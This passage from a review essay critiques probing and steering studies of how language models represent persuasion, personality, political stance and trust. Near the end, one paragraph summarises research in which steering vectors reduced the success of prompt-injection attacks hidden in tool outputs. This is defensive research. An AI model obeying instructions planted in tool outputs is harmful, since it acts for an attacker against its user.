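Kwon also found that the probe was perfect at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, but steering there left the rate at 67%, about the same as without steering. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. The model may compute the intent several layers before using it. However, Kwon notes that steering often becomes effective only at layers after the one where a probe is most accurate, even for features that a model does act on.

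### Signs of persuasion

Studies of persuasion, a social intent, can label the attempt, the method or the outcome. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes for the outcome and the method. They used GPT-4o to write about 100 dialogues for each label and fitted the probes to layer 26 activations of Llama-3.2-3B.

The outcome probe was tested on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. Its AUC was highest in the middle of these conversations, where most of the persuasion takes place. In dialogues between language models, the probe separated successes from failures perfectly by the second-to-last turn.

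In one human conversation, the persuasion probe's score fell sharply when the listener refused to donate, but rose again when the conversation closed with "Have a nice day!" The probe scored friendliness as persuasion, so its output partly reflects sentiment.

Another probe classified the persuader's method as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility. This is closer to intent, but the labels are unreliable. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed at only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore measured how closely the probe's predictions matched GPT-4's, which does not establish whether either is right.

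Whether a listener donates is a perlocutionary effect, meaning an effect that speech has on the listener. Two speakers may have the same intent even if only one succeeds, so a probe for success does not measure intent.

### Personality as an instruction

Yeo and colleagues cite a personality study among the sources for their claim about social meaning. A personality trait is a lasting tendency and does not show what a person is trying to do in a given message, since an agreeable person can warn, complain or apologise.

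Ju and colleagues studied the traits of neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness in 11 models. Each prompt told the model to be an assistant with one of these personalities and then asked for its opinion of something, such as the island of Murano. The researchers fitted a linear probe at each layer to the last token of the prompt.

The paper measures how much the activation reduces the probe's uncertainty about the trait. With three equally common traits, the initial uncertainty is ln 3, or about 1.10, so a perfect probe would score 1.10. (The paper's formula uses base-2 logarithms, which would give 1.58, but its results level off at 1.10.) The table shows averages for several groups of layers.

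| Model | Layers 0–3 | Layers 4–7 | Layers 12–15 | Layers 20–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

Instruction tuning made little difference to Llama but a larger one to Qwen's middle layers. Near-perfect scores are unsurprising because the prompt names the trait, so a search for the word "Neuroticism" would also be right every time. The probes show that models carry this instruction to the position where the reply begins, but do not show that they can recognise a neurotic writer.

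Ju and colleagues then used the probes to change the personality of the reply while the prompt still requested the original one. For each new token, they checked at every layer whether the probe already predicted the target trait. If it did not, they added

Δ = (σ⁻¹(p) − b − w · h) w / ‖w‖²

Here h is the activation, w and b are the probe's weights and constant for the target trait, p is the desired probability, and σ⁻¹(p) is the weighted sum that produces p. Δ is the smallest change to h that reaches p. In the worked example, the weights (1,−1) give the negative text at (1,3) a sum of −2. A probability of 0.88 requires a sum of 2, so Δ is (2,−2), which moves the text to (3,1).

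A separate classifier judged whether the edited replies expressed the target trait. Changing agreeableness to neuroticism worked 45% of the time in Llama 2 7B Chat and 49% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The reverse change worked only 2% and 3% of the time. Giving the models examples of the target personality, without intervening on the activations, achieved the reverse change 7% and 13% of the time.

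Ju and colleagues suggest that this conversion is hard because the two traits lie far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them. But the distance is the same both ways, so it can't explain why one direction worked so much better. Another reason may be that the classifier labels a reply neurotic if it contains even a few neurotic details. In one example, an edited reply from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct described Murano as lovely and peaceful, as an agreeable assistant might, but still included fidgeting and a "nervous smile".

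The edits barely affected the models' scores on a broad knowledge test, so the method did not succeed simply by damaging the models. The method provides some causal evidence that changing a model's activations can change its assigned personality. It does not test how the model represents another person's personality. That representation may differ from the one for the model's assigned personality, since Claude has nearly separate emotion vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker.

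### Political perspective from a name

Kim and colleagues prompted models to write statements by 552 American politicians, almost all of them members of Congress in 2019–2021. Each prompt ended with a phrase such as "In 2019, [NAME] said that". The labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The researchers fitted a penalised linear regression to the output of each attention head and tested it on politicians it had not been trained on. They compared the predicted and actual rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical.

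| Model | Best head, linear | Best head, non-linear | Best head, shuffled labels | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.152 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.140 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.156 | 0.720 |

The results with shuffled labels are about what chance would produce when selecting the best of 1,024 heads. Non-linear probes did no better overall than linear ones, so the findings meet the researchers' stricter standard for a linear representation.

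Party membership explains much of the correlation, so a high value alone doesn't show that the models represent a scale from liberal to conservative. If the two parties were equally large and every Democrat voted to the left of every Republican, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ranked the politicians within each party at random would have a correlation of 0.75. Under the same assumptions, a probe that separates the parties perfectly and reaches 0.854 has a correlation of about 0.42 within each party, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.42 is about 0.854. The models therefore probably encode more than party, but their ranking within each party is much less accurate than the overall correlation suggests. Reporting the correlation for each party separately would test this.

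The names also make it unclear whether the probe detects a political perspective or facts the model has learned about particular people. The last column of the table gives results for 400 news outlets, where the prompt asked for a statement from each outlet. An average of the 32 best probes predicted the outlets' political slant without refitting. A probe that had only memorised politicians would fail this test, though the models may also have learned facts about the outlets.

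The scale transfers less well outside the United States. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the same probes' predictions correlated at 0.531 with the positions of 411 political parties around the world. The correlation was 0.92 in New Zealand but negative in some countries. The probes seem to have learned a contrast that suits American politics and some similar systems. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues likewise warn that a single axis can confuse different political concepts.

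To test for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues steered the most predictive heads along their probes' weights while the models wrote essays on nine issues, such as immigration and gun control. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative the essays were, and its ratings of a sample closely matched those of ten people with different political views. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and the ratings was 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna.

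The effect of steering depended strongly on the layer. Steering heads in Llama's first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in the last 11 gave −0.022. But one head in layer 26, among those last 11, predicted the politicians' scores with a correlation of 0.840, almost as well as the best head in the model.

This is good evidence that a model can represent and use the political perspective it has been asked to adopt. However, political stance is different from intent, because a liberal and a conservative may both want to persuade the reader, and two liberals may have different intents, such as persuading a reader or consoling a friend after an election.

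### Political perspective from a text

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was not given the writers' names, so it had to detect their party from the text. A logistic regression probe at layer 18 separated Republican from Democratic tweets with a cross-validated AUC of 0.935. When asked directly for the writer's party, the model answered correctly 64.4% of the time.

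These figures are not directly comparable, because one is an AUC and the other an accuracy, and only the probe was trained on labelled tweets. The probe could also be identifying individual politicians by the places, slogans and causes they mention, unless each politician's tweets are all in either the training data or the test data.

The mean-difference vector had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes this as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. A simpler explanation is that tweets vary in many ways unrelated to party, and a fitted probe can cancel out some of that variation while a mean difference cannot, as with formality in the worked example.

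Tam also steered the model along the probe's direction while it completed 150 political prompts. Steering left made it describe "Medicare for All" as more equitable, and steering right made it predict "a nightmare for taxpayers". Other results did not follow party lines. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it, and steering left made it attribute to Barack Obama a warning against adding judges to the Supreme Court. Removing the direction made a sentence about Bernie Sanders neutral but left the one about Medicare for All sounding conservative. The direction affects what the model writes but does not reliably control its political position.

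## Two direct studies of trust

The two studies that looked for trust in a model's activations examined different kinds of trust. Yeo and colleagues asked whether models encode how much a reader believes the writer of a text. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model represents one person's trust in another.

### Meanings of trust

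A text can describe one person's trust in another, but the reader's trust in the writer is a separate judgement that the text need not mention. Suppose a man tells the police, "I'd trust my brother with my life, and he was at home all night." The man trusts his brother, but the police may not trust the man.

A third meaning of trust is the reliability of the language model itself, and how far people should depend on it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that even this is "not one thing", because it varies between systems, individuals and contexts. Neither of the two direct studies is relevant to this meaning, because it concerns people's attitudes to a machine rather than what the machine represents.

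Psychologists also separate trust from trustworthiness. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) uses definitions from the organisational psychologist Roger Mayer and two co-authors. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about whether the other party is competent (ability), means well (benevolence) and keeps to acceptable principles (integrity). *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) adds a distinction between actual and perceived trustworthiness, which differ when, for example, a swindler convinces people that he is honest.

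In these terms, Yeo and colleagues studied perceived trustworthiness, and Debnath and colleagues studied trust.

### The reviews and their labels

Yeo and colleagues used PEACE-Reviews, a collection of 1,400 texts that two of them had built earlier. Yeo and Jaidka (2023, *The PEACE-Reviews dataset*) asked 700 people to recall one good and one bad experience with an expensive product or service. Each person named the main emotion they had felt and then answered six questions, such as whether the product was important to them and whether it was what they had wanted. The six answers together make up one "review". The reviews average 190 tokens and range from 68 to 1,821.

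The original collection had no trust ratings. Yeo and Jaidka added readers' judgements two years later in *Understanding Annotator Perception*. They recruited 365 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each review received ratings from two of these people, for trustworthiness among other things, and the researchers averaged the two.

For the probing study, Yeo and colleagues converted the five-point trust scale into two labels, "low" for average ratings below 3 and "high" for ratings of 3 or above. If one reader gives a review 2 and another gives it 4, the average is 3 and the label is "high", but if the second reader gives it 3 instead, the average drops to 2.5 and the label becomes "low". Many labels may therefore depend on one point from one reader, which limits how accurate any probe can be. Researchers who use the Stanford politeness data usually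 avoid this problem by dropping the middle half of the ratings.

The labels record which reviews two strangers found believable. They don't separate honest reviews from dishonest ones, because nobody asked the writers to lie and most of the reviews were presumably sincere.

### One probe for each attention head

Yeo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all instruction-tuned. The prompt told the model that it was an evaluator of perceived trustworthiness, gave it a review and asked for one word, "high" or "low". The researchers recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, just before the model would answer. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each head, training on 80% of the reviews and testing on the other 20%.

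For each model, the table gives the accuracy of the best head, the best result from a small non-linear network, and the accuracy of the model's own answers before and after fine-tuning on the trust labels.

| Model | Best linear probe | Best non-linear probe | Model's own answers | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 64.8% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.8% | 65.5% | 56.1% | 63.3% |
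| Mistral 7B | 66.9% | 67.6% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is linearly accessible in all three models. Their probes were far less accurate than those for sentiment, where Di Palma and colleagues' probes were right more than 90% of the time, or for stated intent, where Kwon's probes made no errors. Some of the difference must come from the labels, because even fine-tuning the models on the trust labels did not raise their accuracy above 67%.

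To interpret 66.5%, we need to know what a useless probe would score. Yeo and colleagues don't report how many reviews have each label, but we can work it out from the scores they publish for the models' answers. These include an F1 score for each label and a weighted average of the two, in which each label counts in proportion to its share of the reviews. For Qwen, the scores are 0.630 for "low", 0.460 for "high" and 0.536 for the weighted average. If s is the share of "low" reviews, then

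0.630 s + 0.460 (1 − s) = 0.536

which gives s = 0.45. The scores for Llama and Mistral give the same answer. About 55% of the reviews are therefore "high", and a rule that always answers "high" would be right 55% of the time. The best probes beat that rule by 7 to 12 percentage points.

### How much luck could contribute

Llama and Mistral each have 32 layers with 32 attention heads per layer. The researchers fitted one probe per head, or 1,024 for each model, and reported the one that did best on the test reviews, so some of that probe's performance will be due to luck.

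Suppose that every probe is useless, that the two labels are equally common, and that the probes make independent errors. The test set has 280 reviews, 20% of 1,400. The standard error of each probe's accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 280) = 0.030

or 3.0 percentage points. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.25 standard errors above the mean. The best useless probe would therefore score about

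50% + 3.25 × 3.0% ≈ 60%

The figure for Qwen, which has 28 layers of 28 heads and so 784 probes, is only slightly lower.

The calculation assumed that the two labels are equally common, but 55% of reviews are labelled "high", so a useless probe can gain a little by answering "high" more often than "low". This raises the expected best score to at most 61%. The calculation also assumed that the probes are independent, which makes the expected best score too high if they share mistakes.

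Luck is very unlikely to explain the results for Llama and Mistral. Under the assumptions above, the chance that any of 1,024 useless probes would reach 66.5% is below one in 10,000. Luck is a more plausible explanation for Qwen's 61.8%. With balanced labels, the best head would score at least that high by luck about 4% of the time. If 55% of the labels are "high" and the probes predict "high" two-thirds of the time, as Qwen's best probe seems to, this rises to about 12%.

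The reported accuracies still overestimate accuracy on new reviews, because the researchers chose the head and measured its accuracy on the same texts. A random split may inflate them further because each person wrote two reviews. When one is in the test set, the other is usually in the training set, so a probe might learn the writer's style.

Yeo and colleagues also fitted two probes to the residual stream at each layer, one after the attention heads and one after the MLP. Llama had only 64 of these probes, and the best of 64 useless probes would score about 57% by chance. The researchers report that trustworthiness was at least as decodable from the residual stream as from single heads, with the highest accuracy between layers 18 and 24. All three models therefore probably encode something related to the labels.

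The non-linear probes perform about as well as the linear ones, which the study treats as evidence that the trust signal is mostly linear. However, their accuracies differ from those of the linear probes by −1.7 to +3.7 points, and each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 3, so a modest advantage for non-linear probes would be hard to detect with so few test reviews. With the non-linear probes, the best layer also moved from 24 to 16 in Llama, from 25 to 2 in Qwen and from 32 to 10 in Mistral, so a single "best head" is evidently a poor guide to where the information is.

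### What the models answered

In all three models, the best probe was more accurate than the model's own answer, by 10 points in Llama, 6 in Qwen and 2 in Mistral. Llama may encode information about trustworthiness that its answers don't reflect, but the gap alone doesn't establish this.

The published F1 scores suggest another reason, which is that Llama and Qwen were stricter than the human readers. The scores imply that Llama answered "low" for about 62% of the reviews and Qwen for about 74%, although only 45% had that label. Mistral answered "low" for about 46%, and its answers were nearly as accurate as its best probe.

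A probe learns the readers' cut-off between "high" and "low" from the training labels, while a prompted model has to set its own without them. If Llama ranks the reviews in much the same order as the readers but puts its cut-off in the wrong place, a probe could correct the cut-off without finding any further information. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so comparing the probe's AUC with the AUC of Llama's preference for "high" over "low" would show whether the probe does more than correct it.

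The prompt also makes the result harder to interpret, because the activation comes from the token just before the model answers a question about trustworthiness. A successful probe may therefore be detecting the answer the model is about to give. Mistral's best head is in its last layer, where we would expect to find that answer. Tak and colleagues' emotion probes had the same weakness. Maheswaran and Desarkar found that emotion was much easier to decode from the last token after a short question about it than without one.

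The study did not test whether models encode trustworthiness when the prompt doesn't ask about it. A researcher could test this by asking a different question about the same reviews, such as what the product was. The study also did not compare the probes with a bag-of-words classifier or with review length, although readers may well find a detailed review more believable than a short one.

### Whether pretraining produced the signal

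According to the study's abstract, models encode trust cues "during pretraining", but neither of the two analyses offered as evidence supports this claim.

The first compares how strongly each head responds to the two kinds of review. For each head, the researchers added up the absolute values of the activation's entries, averaged the totals over the "high" reviews and over the "low" ones, and subtracted:

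Δ = average total for "high" reviews − average total for "low" reviews

They then divided every Δ by the largest absolute Δ in the same model, so the most extreme head always scores 1 or −1, even if the labels are random. A comparison with shuffled labels would show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

This measure also ignores direction. If a head produced the activation (2,0) for every trustworthy review and (0,2) for every untrustworthy one, Δ would be zero because the totals are equal, but a probe would separate the two groups perfectly.

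The second analysis compares each model before and after fine-tuning on the trust labels with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning raised the probes' accuracy slightly at some layers but didn't change which layers gave the highest accuracy. Yeo and colleagues reasonably infer that fine-tuning sharpened an existing signal. They then attribute that signal to pretraining.

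But all three models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have created the signal, strengthened it or left it unchanged. Finding out which would require comparing them with their base models, which are publicly available for all three families. Di Palma and colleagues, Keeman and Kwon made this comparison for sentiment, emotion and intent.

### Fairness, certainty and accountability

Yeo and colleagues also fitted probes for 20 appraisals, eight emotions, two intentions (buying the product again and promoting it to others) and how helpful the review was. They report that the best-decoded variables included fairness, certainty, goal relevance, joy and "accountability-self" (how far the writer holds themselves responsible). Difficulty, disgust and control by circumstances were harder to decode. Earlier research links several of the best-decoded variables to trust, so Yeo and colleagues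 conclude that the models' trust signals have a psychological basis.

This conclusion needs evidence that the model represents trustworthiness and fairness in related ways, but the study shows only that separate probes can decode each from the same activations. Both probes could do well even if the model encoded fairness and trustworthiness along orthogonal directions. Comparing the directions of the two probes, or checking whether the fairness probe's score predicts the trust label, would be a more direct test.

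The ranking of the variables may also reflect how common each label is. It uses F1, which rewards a probe for answering "high" when most of the labels are "high". A rule that always does so has an F1 of

2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of "high" labels. This is 0.33 when p is 20% and 0.89 when p is 80%. The writers were describing expensive purchases, so most of them probably rated the experience as relevant to their goals, and few of them probably felt much disgust. Disgust was the main emotion in only 2% of the reviews, compared with 19% for joy. These are the differences in F1 that we would expect even from probes that had learned nothing.

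For trustworthiness itself, p is 55%, so always answering "high" gives an F1 of 0.71. The best heads scored 0.66, 0.69 and 0.67. If these F1 scores are for the "high" label, all three are lower than the constant answer's, although the heads' accuracy is clearly better.

The six questions in the original survey could explain some of the other results. They asked writers directly whether the product was important to them, whether it was what they wanted, whether it was pleasant to use and whether it met their expectations. Nearly every review therefore contains an explicit statement about goal relevance for a probe to detect.

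It is also unclear whether the appraisal ratings came from the reviews' writers or from readers. Yeo and colleagues describe them as the writers' own ratings on a five-point scale, but the writers in the original survey used a seven-point scale. The Mechanical Turk readers later rated the same appraisals, and their ratings agreed only moderately at best with the writers'. If the labels came from the readers, a reader who found a review convincing may also have rated it higher on fairness and certainty.

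### Katherine, Alice and a base model

Debnath and colleagues studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, because it is fully open. It is a base model, so instruction tuning can't have produced their results.

The texts were one-line stories about Katherine and Alice, two software engineers on the same team. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 100 stories in which one of them shows it towards the other and 100 in which she does the opposite. In one story about willingness, Alice plans an event because Katherine is too busy. In its counterpart, Katherine asks for help and Alice tells her to contact IT support.

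The researchers turned each pair of story sets into a vector:

1. They ran the stories through GPT-J and averaged the activations over all the tokens in a story, separately for each layer.
2. They averaged over the 100 positive stories and the 100 negative ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.
3. They averaged the resulting 28 mean-difference vectors to get a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

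Each concept has two versions, because Katherine's trust in Alice differs from Alice's trust in Katherine. The study compares Katherine's trust in Alice with the concepts that theories of trust associate with it, using the relevant version of each. For example, Alice's competence and Katherine's confidence in Alice should both matter for Katherine's trust.

The third step, averaging across layers, discards information about how the layers differ. Other studies have found that a concept's direction can change from layer to layer and that only some layers affect the output. Layers with large activations also dominate the average. If one layer gives the vector (1,0) and a later one gives (0,10), the average is (0.5,5), which points almost the same way as the later layer's vector. In most transformers, the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so the final vectors probably reflect GPT-J's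 later layers much more than its early ones.

### Ranking five theories of trust

Debnath and colleagues took their concepts from five theories:

- Stephen Marsh treats trust as something a computer can calculate, the probability that another party will act helpfully or at least do no harm.
- Mayer's theory defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which depends on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.
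- Daniel McAllister distinguishes trust that comes from beliefs about someone's competence and reliability from trust that comes from an emotional bond.
- Harrison McKnight and colleagues ask how people come to trust someone they have only just met, and include a person's general readiness to trust and the assurance that institutions provide.
- Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone describe trust as a state of mind made up of beliefs about another person's competence, willingness and predictability.

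The researchers reduced each theory to five to ten concepts and calculated the cosine between each concept's vector and the vector for Katherine's trust. They ranked the theories by their average cosine and by the number of concepts with a cosine above 0.6. They chose this threshold using a separate set of 30 concepts, half favourable, such as friendliness, and half unfavourable, such as jealousy. Taking both directions into account, about a fifth of the pairs in that set had a cosine above 0.6.

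The table gives their results, together with the averages after removing two concepts, risk and benevolence.

| Theory | Concepts | Average cosine | Average without risk and benevolence | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 10 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 8 |
| Marsh | 9 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 7 |
| McAllister | 5 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 4 |
| McKnight | 6 | 0.664 | 0.826 | 5 |
| Mayer | 9 | 0.453 | 0.725 | 5 |

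Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi's theory. Mayer's theory comes last because two of its nine concepts, risk and benevolence, have negative cosines with trust (−0.846 and −0.143). The other seven average about 0.72, almost the same as Castelfranchi's average. McKnight's theory also includes benevolence. Without it, McKnight's average rises to 0.826 and Castelfranchi's theory is no longer first.

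Both exceptions are strange. In the positive stories for risk, Katherine is willing to take a risk to help Alice, and in the negative ones she is unwilling. In the positive stories for benevolence, Alice helps kindly, and in the negative ones she causes trouble out of spite. It is hard to see why a vector for kindness versus spite would point slightly away from trust when the vector for cooperation has a cosine of 0.896 with trust.

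Debnath and colleagues suggest that GPT-J doesn't associate these ideas with trust in the way the theories do. The stories could also be responsible. Stories about taking risks may mention emergencies and possible losses, which would move their average away from that of the calmer trust stories. An accidental swap of the positive and negative risk stories could also explain the cosine of −0.846. The correct value would then be 0.846, close to those for competence (0.850) and ability (0.859). The researchers have published their data, so others can check.

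Newer models do seem to connect benevolence with trust in their answers. Lerman and Dover (2025) found that the competence, benevolence and integrity of the people described to a model predicted how much trust it expressed in them.

Counting the concepts above 0.6 favours theories with long lists. Castelfranchi's theory has the most, but they make up 80% of its list, the same share as McAllister's and slightly less than McKnight's 83%. The lists also leave out central parts of some theories. McAllister's five concepts include none about emotional bonds, and McKnight's six don't include a general readiness to trust.

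Comparing only the central ideas of each theory is a fairer test. Castelfranchi's competence, willingness and predictability have an average cosine of 0.817. Mayer's ability, benevolence and integrity average 0.424, or 0.708 without benevolence. Castelfranchi's theory still scores higher, but much of the gap again comes from the puzzling benevolence vector.

Debnath and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures, though they could estimate one by repeating the calculation with random selections of the 100 stories. Without one, we can't tell whether the gap between Castelfranchi's 0.730 and Marsh's 0.697 is more than chance.

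### What the cosines leave open

The study never tests whether the trust vector distinguishes texts that depict trust from texts that don't. Subtracting one average from another produces a vector even when the two sets of texts have no relevant difference. To show that trust is linearly decodable in GPT-J, the researchers would need to score new stories with the vector, preferably stories by another author and about other people, and check that those depicting trust score higher.

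The high cosines show that the vectors aren't just noise, because unrelated noise would rarely produce values around 0.9 in 4,096 dimensions. But the vectors may all reflect something much broader than trust, such as the difference between good and bad behaviour at work. Confidence, experience, reputation, cooperation and responsibility all have cosines between 0.89 and 0.93 with trust, so little of each vector can be specific to its own concept.

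The ranking also doesn't show whether the vector captures who trusts whom. The cosine between the vectors for Katherine's trust in Alice and Alice's trust in Katherine would help answer this. A value near 1 would suggest that the vector represents a friendly team, while a much lower one would suggest that GPT-J represents the two relationships separately, as Claude seems to do with the emotions of two speakers.

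Debnath and colleagues propose adding their vectors to a model's activations to make it behave in a more trustworthy way, but they did not test this. Yeo and colleagues did not steer or ablate anything either, so neither study can show that a model uses the signal.

### Causal tests of related kinds of trust

Experiments on related questions show what a causal test could look like. In October 2026, Lasnier and colleagues studied an assistant's trust in its user, meaning its willingness to act on claims it can't check. They had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies, one trusting and one wary. In one conversation, a user wants to overwrite a shared code repository and says they have already told the other volunteers to delete their copies. The trusting reply gives a command that overwrites everything, while the wary reply gives a version that stops if anyone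 has added new work. Both replies help the user, so distrust here doesn't mean refusal.

The researchers then trained one steering vector for each layer, so that adding the vectors made the trusting replies more likely and subtracting them made the wary ones more likely. They did this for six instruction-tuned models, using 1,800 conversations for training and 200 for testing. Another model compared a new steered reply with a new unsteered one and judged which was more trusting. Steering worked in both directions in all six models. The judge agreed with human raters on 78% of 60 comparisons.

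This is good evidence that adding a vector can change how much a model relies on what it is told. Another result suggests that the effect depends on the source of the information. The researchers tested the models on tasks in which an attacker hid instructions in the output of a tool, such as a list of bank transactions. Subtracting the vectors from both the user's messages and the tool outputs lowered the attackers' success rate against Qwen3.5-27B from 33.6% to 7.1%. Subtracting them only from the user's messages gave no such protection.

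It is weaker evidence that models represent a user's trustworthiness along these directions. Lasnier and colleagues optimised the vectors to change the reply, as DAS does, rather than to match a distinction the model makes without intervention. A vector added to the user's words might work like an extra instruction to be careful. The researchers also trained a second set to add to the reply instead of the user's message. These vectors had a similar effect, but their cosines with the first set were between −0.06 and 0.17. At least two nearly unrelated sets of directions can therefore produce similar behaviour, and Lasnier and colleagues caution that steering doesn't establish a unique trust direction. They did find that their vectors were nearly at right angles to known directions for refusal and flattery.

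A vector for another trait can also make a model act more trustingly. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a steering vector from the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another. It then tested the vector in the Trust Game, where an investor hands over money hoping the other player will return some of the proceeds. Adding the vector raised the model's average investment from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. Giving in the Dictator Game requires no trust because the giver expects nothing back, so the higher investments could reflect generosity rather than greater confidence in the other player.

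Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, came closer to testing the same signal with both probes and interventions. They studied models that process images as well as text, mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gave the model screenshots of news articles, changed only the name of the newspaper at the top, and asked whether the source was credible. The model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" ranged from 6.32 for the *New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. The ranking of the eight outlets by this difference closely matched professional ratings (rank correlation 0.88).

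A simple probe classified outlets as high or low credibility without error at every layer, including the first. To check this result, Liao and Cao gave each outlet a random label. The probes still reached 64% on average, so part of their success came from recognising names. Liao and Cao then fitted probes to predict the model's credibility score for an outlet left out of the training data. These probes did best at layer 19, where they explained 79% of the variance.

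Patching pointed to similar layers. Liao and Cao took activations from a run with the *Daily Mail* and put them into a run with the *National Enquirer*. This had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers. Patching at layer 19 moved the credibility score 37% of the way to the *Daily Mail*'s, and patching in the late layers moved it nearly all the way. Steering with a feature from layer 20 reduced the advantage of well-regarded outlets by 41%. It also changed the scores of seven outlets that Liao and Cao had not used to find the feature.

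These tests establish much more than either trust study, but about a different kind of trust. The model recalled a famous newspaper's reputation, much as Kim and colleagues' models recalled the politics of a named member of Congress. The people who wrote the PEACE reviews have no reputation to recall, so a model has to assess them from what they write.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) computed mean-difference vectors from two models' activations as they read reports from different sources. One vector separated reports with sound research methods from reports with specious ones, and it still worked on topics it had not been fitted to, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.92. Another was meant to separate possible statistics from impossible ones in reports that described the same methods. Its AUCs were 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than chance, and a non-linear probe did no better. The models evidently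 encoded whether a report sounded methodical but not whether its numbers could be true. A probe for perceived trustworthiness could also succeed by detecting how a text sounds, since human readers judge strangers partly by how they sound.

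## Whether a trust signal differs from sentiment

A text may seem trustworthy simply because it is favourable, so a probe that predicts trust labels could be detecting sentiment. Neither of the two direct studies rules this out, because neither removed sentiment from its trust signal. This gap is especially important because the case for a linear trust signal rests partly on an analogy with sentiment and emotion.

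### The argument from analogy

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models represent affective meanings, such as sentiment and emotion, linearly.
2. People build judgements of trust out of affect and appraisals.
3. Models therefore represent trust linearly too.

Yeo and colleagues supply both premises, but they present the conclusion as something to test. They describe appraisals such as fairness and certainty, together with emotional cues, as the psychological basis of credibility judgements.

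The first premise is well supported for sentiment but much less so for arousal or politeness. The second is incomplete, since theories of trust also include ability and integrity, which are not emotions. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would depend on how the components of trust combine.

If they combine as a weighted sum, the conclusion follows. Suppose that the dot products v · h and c · h give the warmth and competence that a model attributes to a writer, and that trust is a times the first plus b times the second. Then

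trust = a(v · h) + b(c · h) = (av + bc) · h

so trust has a direction of its own, av + bc.

In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) built a vector for a social judgement of faces this way. They described the shapes of 300 computer-generated faces with 50 numbers each, asked people how trustworthy and how dominant the faces looked, and computed a vector for each trait from the ratings. They then combined the two vectors in equal parts, towards more dominance and less trustworthiness, to get a vector for threat. It was nearly identical to the vector they computed directly from people's ratings of threat.

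### Where a weighted sum fails

Competence makes a friend more reassuring but an enemy more alarming. A weighted sum of intent and competence can't capture this, because it gives competence the same effect whatever the person's intentions. In this invented example, the benefit of relying on someone is instead their intent multiplied by their competence.

| Person | Intent | Competence | Benefit | Best linear prediction |
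|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able friend | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clumsy friend | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clumsy enemy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Able enemy | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

If the four kinds of people are equally common, the best weighted sum explains half of the variance and gives competence a weight of zero, so it measures only friendliness. This failure may not show up with a yes-or-no label, because a linear rule can still separate the competent friend from the other three.

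Both threat vectors came from linear fits, so their match doesn't rule out this kind of interaction in people's judgements. When Oosterhof and Todorov changed faces in equal steps along the threat vector, people noticed the changes more at the threatening end, so the relationship was not linear.

Trust could be encoded linearly even if it depends on an interaction between intent and competence. A model could multiply the two in one layer and write the result to the residual stream, where a linear probe could read it. But linear representations of intent and competence don't guarantee that the model performs this extra step. Yeo and colleagues' comparison with non-linear probes was too imprecise to settle the question.

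Trust also runs from one person to another. If a model stored "Katherine trusts Alice" as the sum of a vector for Katherine, one for Alice and one for trust, it would store "Alice trusts Katherine" as the same sum, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, could distinguish them. The model would need different vectors for different roles, much as Claude has nearly separate emotion vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker. Trust could then be linear within each role, but a probe for one role might fail on another. A reader's trust in the writer adds another role, for someone the text may never mention.

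### Valence as a rival explanation

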